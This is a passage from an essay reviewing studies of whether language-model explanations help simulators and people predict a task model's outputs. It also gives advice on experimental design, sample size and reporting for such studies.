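| Original question with background facts added | 96.3% → 96.7% | 82.2% → 83.2% | 1.0 | about 1 |

Across all seven kinds of follow-up question, the average effect falls from about 16 points to about 7. On the questions that GPT-4.1 attempted, its accuracy rose by about 2 points or less in each row of the table.

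The two simulators' gains differ for a similar reason. On the follow-up questions written by GPT-4, explanations raised the weaker simulator's accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7% and the stronger one's from 66.0% to 80.9%. The weaker simulator gained more mainly because it declined more questions at the start. Without explanations, it declined to answer 43% of the questions, compared with 23% for the stronger one.

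The simulator's strength still matters. A strong simulator may infer the task model's likely reasons without the explanation, so the explanation improves its predictions less. So a gain of 31 points doesn't show that an explanation is twice as good as one with a gain of 15 points, unless the same simulator produced both numbers.

### The choice of follow-up questions

The size of the effect also depends on the test questions. It ranges from 1 to 23 points across the table's three rows, even though the explanations in all three describe the same original answers.

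One reason is that the answers to some follow-up questions are easy to predict without an explanation. When the researchers added background facts, the task model kept its original answer about 65% of the time, so a simulator could do fairly well by repeating that answer. On questions written freely by language models, the task model kept its answer only about half the time.

No kind of question produced the largest gains for both simulators. The weaker one usually gained most when a key term was replaced with a synonym or a more general word. For the stronger one, changes to words such as "all" and "some" produced some of the largest gains. A researcher could therefore get a large effect by choosing the right combination of simulator and questions, without improving the explanations.

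Hong and Roth also found that explanations made the simulators less likely to repeat the task model's original answer, especially when that answer was factually wrong. They consider this a benefit. But the simulator is supposed to predict the task model, so switching from a wrong answer is only an improvement if the task model switches too. A model that gets one question wrong may well make the same mistake on the next.

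### The human study

For comparison, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to some of the same questions. They were university students with good English, and most used language models often. The questions came from a set of 50 original questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up.

Everyone predicted first without explanations and then with them, so any benefit from a second attempt counts towards the effect.

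The rise in accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test. If a fifth of the predictions switched between right and wrong, and we treat all predictions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about −1 to 5 percentage points. The study therefore only weakly supports their conclusion that explanations improve people's accuracy.

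### Explanations of unusual behaviour

*Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, studied surprising behaviour in realistic conversations and reached a much less favourable result. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 27B described code containing a function called "randomNum(max, min)" and stated the wrong range of possible values in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error.

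The simulator reads a conversation like this and predicts whether an edit to the prompt would change how often the behaviour occurs. The edits that make no difference are hard to rule out, because a capable language model selected each one as promising enough to test.

Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, made these predictions with and without the task model's own explanation. Ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions for either task model tested. The researchers then trained the task models on detailed reports of what had caused their behaviour. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, which already predicted well from the conversation alone.

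The study also tested three tools that extract information from a network's internal activity. None of them helped Claude Opus 4.8 or simulators from two other companies predict the task model. One of the tools describes the activity in plain language. Its descriptions usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but they included the causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

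Sometimes the tools misled the simulator. In one conversation, Gemma had copied the name "xqc" from an unrelated part of the prompt. The tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. The simulator concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name, and lowered its estimated probability that changing the copied text would matter, from 56% to 32%.

The same paper found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on the other's. When both had trained on the same data, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. This test differs from swapping explanations, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other, but the result is a reason not to read much into the small advantage of self-explanations.

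### Explanations of an energy forecast

In May 2026, Lukassen and colleagues set five tasks in which written explanations of an electricity forecast also failed to improve accuracy. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and served as the simulators. The forecast came from a separate, much simpler model that can't generate explanations.

Only one of the five tasks is a simulation test in the sense used here. For each forecast, the researchers changed the three most influential inputs, which could include the previous week's consumption, and the simulator predicted whether the forecast would go up, go down or stay about the same. Accuracy was 53.3% without the written explanation and 57.9% with it. The difference was not significant (p = .27), with a wide interval of roughly −6 to 20 points.

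The simulators could see a list of feature weights in both conditions, and the written explanation mostly put those weights into words. The result therefore shows whether the explanation adds anything to the weights, but not whether it would help a reader who didn't have them.

The other tasks measure different things. In what the paper calls forward simulation, for example, the simulator estimated the size of the forecast's error. Someone could predict the model's outputs perfectly and still not know the error, because it also depends on how much electricity the household actually used.

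The most worrying result came when the researchers fed the model implausible consumption figures, such as very low ones in winter, and asked the simulators whether its forecasts could be trusted. The simulators recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without written explanations, but only 15% with them. The explanations accurately described how the model had used the implausible figures, and this apparently made the forecasts look reasonable.

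### Why do the results differ?

The studies tested different kinds of behaviour. In a medical dataset, the same few features matter across cases, and the altered case differs in only one or two of them. An explanation that mentions the patient's age raised the risk is probably relevant to what happens when the age changes. In the study of unusual behaviour, the cause was often an odd detail of wording, and nothing suggests that the model was aware of it. *Would this change your answer?* gives this difference in tasks as a possible reason for its less positive result.

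The large variation between datasets in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* fits this account. Explanations helped most on the diabetes dataset, where a few measurements are enough to decide most cases, and least on moral dilemmas, where a model may state a principle and then not follow it.

The simulators also had different information before they saw an explanation. In the energy study, they had the feature weights. In the study of unusual behaviour, they had the full conversation, where the strongest simulators could often find the cause. The simulators in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* were not the strongest available at the time, and the paper acknowledges that better ones might extract more from the explanations or predict better without them. The first would increase the effect, and the second would reduce it.

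The format of the explanation matters more in some tasks than in others. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, chains of thought helped far more than justifications written after the answer. For Llama-3, those justifications raised accuracy by only 3.2 points, while quoting the most important sentence from the passage, with no reasoning, raised it by 16.9. The follow-up question was about the same passage, so text that drew attention to the right part of it helped. In Hong and Roth's study, which had no shared passage, chains of thought and justifications written after the answer did equally well.

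### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A simulator may also make little use of the explanations. In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* with models that classify texts, such as biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. The simulator was given some examples with explanations and then predicted the classifier's outputs on new texts.

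In one baseline condition, the simulators got only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples of the task model's outputs. They still matched more than 70% of its outputs on several datasets.

This is surprising, because the researchers had balanced correct and incorrect outputs, so a simulator that always gave the true class would match only 50% of them. To reach 70%, a simulator must match at least 40% of the task model's errors. The simulators and the task models evidently make many of the same mistakes, perhaps because some texts are ambiguous, and balancing doesn't prevent these shared mistakes from raising the simulators' scores.

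Adding explanations changed few predictions. Three of the four simulators predicted slightly better with explanations, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted worse. On one set of film reviews, the simulators almost always gave the true sentiment, whatever explanations they had seen.

Even the content of the explanations seemed to make little difference. For a model that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked the class "dentist" to the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another showed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against that class. Average simulation accuracy was 71.2% with both methods, although the first explanation looks far more useful.

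Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly classify the texts themselves. The explanations helped most when the texts were hard to classify, such as when the task model had to tell anger from annoyance. Telling the simulators to imitate the task model didn't solve the problem and generally lowered their scores. The researchers note that this doesn't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. The simulators were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently.

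### Hiding the names of the classes

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" can stop simulators from classifying the texts themselves, because they then have to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. *ConSim*, the 2025 framework that Poché and colleagues set out to replicate, used this method.

The new study shows that hiding the class names creates a different problem. The researchers invented an explanation method called classes-as-concepts, which only names the predicted class. If the task model classifies a biography as "surgeon", the explanation is that it detected the concept "surgeon". This is useless when the class names are visible, but when they are hidden, it reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", and the simulator can go back to classifying the texts itself.

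Classes-as-concepts beat every real method in the test with hidden names. It contains no information about how the task model works, so its higher score came from leaking the labels' meanings.

With three professions, a simulator that can't match the labels to the professions will be right about a third of the time. Simulators given the names scored about 71% on the three medical professions, so learning what the labels mean could raise accuracy by almost 40 points.

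Hiding the class names in the explanations as well wouldn't fully solve this, because "operating theatre" reveals "surgeon" almost as clearly. But classes-as-concepts is a useful baseline. If a real method can't beat it, the method's score with hidden names is no evidence that it explains the task model.

### Does a simulator's gain predict a person's?

There is little direct evidence on this question. Hong and Roth compared the predictions of people and language models on the same questions. GPT-3.5 made the same prediction as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% of the time with them. GPT-4.1 matched people about 57% of the time both with and without explanations, averaged across the seven kinds of question.

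Two predictors can agree this often even if they have nothing in common except being right fairly often. Suppose a person is right on 63% of the questions and a simulator on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = 0.63 × 0.80 + 0.37 × 0.20 = 58%

So there is no sign here that the simulators found the same questions difficult as people did.

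A simulator could still be useful if it ranked explanations in the same order as people do, even if its answers to individual questions differed from theirs. Older studies offer some evidence for this. Chen and colleagues found that when their trained models did much better with one explanation than with another, people did too, but they warn that smaller differences may not carry over. Mills and colleagues describe GPT-4's results as broadly consistent with people's, with some disagreements, and recommend using it alongside human studies. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* still treats the match between simulators and people as an open question.

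The size of the effect seems to carry over less well. GPT-4's chains of thought improved GPT-4.1's predictions by about 16 points on average, or 7 when coin flips filled in for the questions it declined, while people gained 2. The comparison is rough, because people saw only some of the questions, and half of their explanations were justifications written after the answer. But people had more room to improve, since they started at 61%, compared with about 72% for GPT-4.1 with coin flips.

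There are good reasons to expect such a gap. A simulator processes every word of a long explanation, and it may have more knowledge of the subject than the person does. It may also have been trained on much the same text as the task model, which would help it predict that model with or without an explanation.

If an explanation improves a simulator's predictions, it contains usable information, but a person may not notice that information or know how to apply it. An explanation that doesn't improve a strong simulator's predictions may still help a person, because the simulator may have already worked out the task model's reasons without it.

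## Which study design gives a trustworthy effect?

For most purposes, the best design is to assign people at random to see explanations or not, test both groups before and after, and compare their Post accuracies after adjusting for Pre accuracy. The table compares this with three alternatives. The last column is the total number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, under assumptions given below.

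| Design | What the result measures | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| One group, tested before and after | Explanations plus practice, fatigue and anything else that changes between rounds | 62 |
| Two random groups, tested only afterwards | The effect of explanations on people who haven't taken a first test | 246 |
| Two random groups, tested before and after | The effect of explanations on people who have taken a first test | 186 |
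| Solomon four-group design | Both of these effects, and whether they differ | 246 for the average effect, 985 for the difference |

The one-group design, which Hase and Bansal used, needs relatively few participants because each person serves as their own comparison. But it can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice, however large the sample.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies of explanations. Just over 55% compared separate groups of people, about 30% put everyone through every condition, and the rest did some of both. Rong and colleagues recommend including a group without explanations. If a study only compares explanation methods with each other, one will come out best even if none helps. They also recommend varying the order when everyone goes through every condition, but this doesn't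 solve the problem that people can't unlearn an explanation before predicting without one.

### Testing people only afterwards

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a fair comparison doesn't require a first test. Leaving it out also means participants can't improve from practice on it. The estimated effect is the explained group's accuracy minus the control group's, instead of Post minus Pre.

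Colin and colleagues gave each condition to different people, partly so that researchers could test a new explanation method later and compare it with the old ones. Reusing the earlier results saves money, but the people who see the new method aren't randomly assigned alongside the earlier groups and may differ from them. Recruiting a new control group each time would avoid this problem.

Without the first test, researchers also can't count gains and losses or tell whether the people who dropped out were weaker than those who stayed. Suppose rereading unexplained examples bores the control group, and its weakest members quit. The control group's average will then be higher, which hides some of the benefit of explanations.

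### Does the first test change the second?

Testing people before they see explanations might make the explanations more useful to them. Someone who has just struggled to predict the model's output on sarcastic reviews may look for sarcasm when she reads the explanations. Ordinary users of a model don't take such a test, so explanations might help them less. Adding a control group that sees no explanations can't reveal this problem, because the test can't change how its members read explanations.

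The Solomon four-group design, named after the psychologist Richard Solomon, can reveal it. Two groups take the first test and two don't, and one group of each pair sees explanations. These are invented Post accuracies:

| | With explanations | Without explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the first test | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| Did not take it | 72% | 70% | 2 points |

Among people without explanations, the first test raised accuracy by 4 points. It also raised the effect of explanations from 2 points to 8. A study with only the two groups that took the first test would give an effect of 8 points, which is correct for people who have taken a test, but other users would gain only 2.

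The design needs no more people than the Post-only design to measure the average of the two effects, but it needs four times as many to detect a 5-point difference between the effects.

The analysis can also produce false positives. Sawilowsky (1996), in *Controlling Experiment-wise Type I Error of Meta-analysis*, examined a popular procedure that uses several significance tests in sequence. Researchers first test whether the pretest changed the treatment's effect. If it didn't, they test for an effect in the groups that took the pretest, then in the groups that didn't, and finally in all four groups combined. Each step adds another chance of a false positive. In simulations where the treatment had no effect, the procedure produced a significant result about 12% to 14% of the time, instead of 5%.

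Sawilowsky recommends the simpler randomised designs because reviews in psychology and related fields have rarely found that a first test changes a treatment's effect. This is sensible for most studies, but people who take a simulation test first learn exactly what they will have to predict later, so the test may influence how they read explanations more than a typical questionnaire would. One large Solomon study of a standard simulation test would be worth running.

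### How many people does a study need?

The answer depends on how much people's scores vary and how well Pre accuracy predicts Post accuracy. Let *n* be the number of people in each of two groups, σ the standard deviation of their scores, and ρ the correlation between Pre and Post accuracy. If σ is the same in both rounds, the estimated effect has the following variance:

| What we compare | Variance of the estimated effect | People per group in the example |
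|---|---|---|
| Post accuracy only | 2σ² ÷ *n* | 123 |
| Changes in accuracy | 4σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ *n* | 123 |
| Post accuracy, adjusted for Pre accuracy | 2σ²(1 − ρ²) ÷ *n* | 93 |

The first formula adds the variances of two group averages, each σ² ÷ *n*. The second replaces σ² with the variance of a person's change in accuracy from Pre to Post, 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is small only if the two scores are closely related. The third removes ρ², the share of the variance in Post accuracy that Pre accuracy predicts.

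The example uses a 5-point effect, σ = 14 points and ρ = 0.5. For 80% power, the effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so for Post accuracy only:

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × 14² ÷ 5² ≈ 123

When the correlation ρ is 0.5, comparing changes in accuracy requires as many people as ignoring Pre accuracy, because 2(1 − ρ) equals 1. The adjusted analysis requires only 75% as many. With a lower correlation, comparing changes requires more people than ignoring Pre accuracy. In *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance in randomized clinical trials*, Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007) recommend adding one person per group, because the formulas slightly underestimate the number needed in small studies.

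Under these assumptions, a Post-only study with 30 people per group, as in Colin and colleagues' experiment, could reliably detect effects of about 10 points or more. That is enough to detect the effect of the best heatmaps of huskies and wolves, but not a modest benefit.

The adjusted analysis needs fewer people but takes more of each person's time. Researchers could instead skip the first test and give everyone twice as many items afterwards. If half of the variance in scores came from lasting differences between people and half from luck, the correlation between the two tests would be 0.5. Doubling the number of items would halve the variance due to luck and leave 75% of the total variance, so this study would also need 93 people per group. With a higher correlation, the first test is a better use of time than the extra items.

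Researchers have to guess ρ before they start. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment of patient-reported outcomes*, calculated 464 such correlations from 20 medical trials. The average was 0.50, with a range from −0.13 to 0.91. Guessing too high makes the study too small. Researchers who assume 0.7 will recruit 63 people per group, but if the correlation turns out to be 0.3, their chance of detecting a 5-point effect is about 56% instead of 80%.

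### Why the number of items matters

The calculation so far gives only the number of people a study needs to measure the effect on the particular items in its test. Researchers usually want to know about movie reviews in general, not the 16 they used. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) points out that this applies even if they didn't draw the items at random, since they could have chosen others.

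Explanations help more with some items than with others. Let τ be the standard deviation of the effect between items, and *m* the number of items. If both groups answer the same items, the variance for the adjusted analysis becomes:

Variance = 2σ²(1 − ρ²) ÷ *n* + τ² ÷ *m*

Adding people reduces only the first part. The next table assumes that τ is 8 points and, for simplicity, keeps σ at 14 however many items there are:

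| Items in the test | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 64 | 135 |
| 32 | 248 |
| 16 | No number is enough |

With 16 items, even an unlimited number of participants would give only about a 71% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. *Power contours* (2019) describes the same limit for psychology experiments. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language production* (2024) also shows it, in estimates of power for a laboratory experiment on how the sounds of words affect speech. With 90 items, about 25 participants were enough for 80% power, but with 20 or 40 items, adding participants never raised power to 80%.

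A study can include more items without making anyone's test longer. Arora and colleagues split their participants into five cohorts, each with different test reviews, so that their conclusions wouldn't depend on a few examples. Each person had ten test reviews, so the study could cover up to 50. In our example, ten items would never be enough, but 50 items spread over five cohorts would require about 154 people per group.

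### Should the second round use new items?

If people predict the same items twice, differences in item difficulty cancel out, and researchers can count how many predictions improve and how many get worse. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparing results item by item whenever a study reuses items, because this removes much of the noise.

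The drawback of asking people the same questions twice is that they may stick to an answer they remember, even if the explanations would have led them to a better one. This makes the measured effect too small. A control group corrects only for the general benefit of a second attempt.

New items avoid that problem but may be easier or harder than the old ones. If people's accuracy varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points, average accuracy on two random sets of 16 items will typically differ by about 7 points. In a one-group study, that difference would look like an effect of the explanations.

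Researchers can make the two sets similar by matching them on the model's outputs, the model's accuracy, text length and people's accuracy in a pilot study. They can then give half of each group set A first and the other half set B first. If set A is 5 points easier, half of each group loses 5 points in the second round and the other half gains 5.

With a control group, a difference in difficulty between the sets affects both groups, so it is much less likely to create a false effect. Swapping the sets is still useful, because otherwise the result applies only to the second set.

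New items also tend to lower the correlation between rounds, because people can't repeat a lucky guess on the same item. If ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the adjusted analysis needs 112 people per group instead of 93, and a comparison of changes needs 172 instead of 123. For the forward test, which is meant to measure what people can apply to new inputs, it is usually worth recruiting the extra people. Repeated items make more sense when researchers want to know which predictions an explanation changes.

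### Analysing single answers

Instead of comparing average scores, researchers can analyse every prediction separately. This makes it easier to deal with missing answers, and with people who saw different items. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so the usual choice is a logistic model, which predicts the log-odds of a right answer:

Log-odds of a correct prediction = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × phase + *b*₂ × group + *b*₃ × phase × group + person + item

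"Phase" is 0 in the first round and 1 in the second. "Group" is 0 for the control group and 1 for the explained group. The coefficients then mean the following:

- *b*₀ is the control group's starting level.
- *b*₁ is the control group's change between rounds.
- *b*₂ is the difference between the groups in the first round.
- *b*₃ is how much more the explained group changed than the control group.

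The effect of the explanations is *b*₃, the difference in differences on the log-odds scale. A study without a control group can estimate only a single change between rounds.

The last two terms are random effects. They account for differences in people's skill and items' difficulty, so the analysis doesn't treat 20 answers from one person as answers from 20 people. *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008) argues for such models in language research, where many people respond to the same items.

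A model with only these two terms doesn't let the effect of explanations vary between people or items, so its confidence intervals will be too narrow, for the same reason that a study needs many items. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends adding random slopes, which let the effect vary, unless the model becomes too complicated to fit. Arora and colleagues' model included a random effect for the cohort but none for individual people or items.

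### When the coefficient has the wrong sign

When groups start from different accuracies, the choice of scale can reverse a result, so *b*₃ can have the opposite sign from the effect in percentage points. Suppose the control group's accuracy rises from 80% to 88.9%, which doubles its odds of a correct prediction, and the explained group's accuracy rises from 60% to 73%, which multiplies its odds by only 1.8. The explained group gains more percentage points, but *b*₃ is about −0.10 because that group's odds grow by a smaller factor.

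The explained group reached 73%. That is better than the 68.9% it would have reached by gaining 8.9 points like the control group, but worse than the 75% it would have reached if its odds had doubled.

The blog Data Colada warns about such reversals and adds that switching to a linear model hides the problem without fixing it. The blog post *Interaction terms in nonlinear models* (2008) quotes the economists Ai and Norton, who warn that standard software doesn't calculate the right significance test for the effect on the original scale. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) write that researchers who overlook such issues may get "the technically correct answer to the wrong question".

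In a randomised study, where such reversals are unlikely, researchers can avoid the interaction by modelling only the second-round answers, with group and Pre accuracy as predictors. The group coefficient is then the effect in log-odds, and its sign matches that of the adjusted difference in percentage points. With either model, they should convert the result into percentage points, with a confidence interval, since few readers can interpret log-odds.

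### What should a study report?

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of user studies, found that many lacked rigour and called for standard reporting guidelines. Rong and colleagues want studies to report the number of people in each group, how researchers recruited and paid them, and the exact conditions and statistical tests. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, want studies to describe users' expertise in the subject, in AI and in data analysis.

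For an explanation effect, readers need the following information:

| What to report | Error this helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Pre and Post accuracy in each group, not just the difference | Treating gains from 60% and from 90% as equivalent |
| The control group's change, and what its members did while others read explanations | Crediting explanations with the benefits of practice |
| How researchers formed the groups | Mistaking existing differences between people for an effect |
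| How often the task model gave each output and how often it was right, with people's accuracy for each case | Mistaking knowledge of the truth, or a habit of saying "positive", for knowledge of the model |
| What people could see while predicting, including explanations, outputs and true labels | Mistaking a leaked or copied answer for understanding |
| Whether the second round repeated the items, and how researchers matched any new ones | Mistaking memory or easier items for learning |
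| The numbers of people and items, and a confidence interval that allows for both | Applying a result from a few reviews to all reviews |
| Dropouts, skipped items and excluded answers in each group | Mistaking the loss of weak participants for improvement |
| Every comparison made, and which ones researchers had planned | Taking the luckiest of many results at face value |
| The smallest effect that the study could reliably detect | Reading an uncertain result as proof of no effect |
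| Participants' relevant expertise | Assuming that what helped students will help doctors |

Hase and Bansal showed participants the true label of each example, but Colin and colleagues left the labels out because they thought labels could bias people. Two studies that differ in this way may get different effects from equally good explanations.

Readers can trust a study's comparisons more if the researchers listed them before seeing the data. Rong and colleagues recommend registering the study plan online, including the hypotheses, the measures, the number of participants and the rules for excluding data. This makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

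Card and colleagues also recommend sharing the raw data. For a simulation study, that means every prediction, along with the phase, the group, the task model's output, and anonymous codes for the person and the item. Other researchers could then count gains and losses, try another scale or check whether a few items produced the whole effect. They could also estimate σ, ρ and τ, which they would otherwise have to guess when planning a new study.
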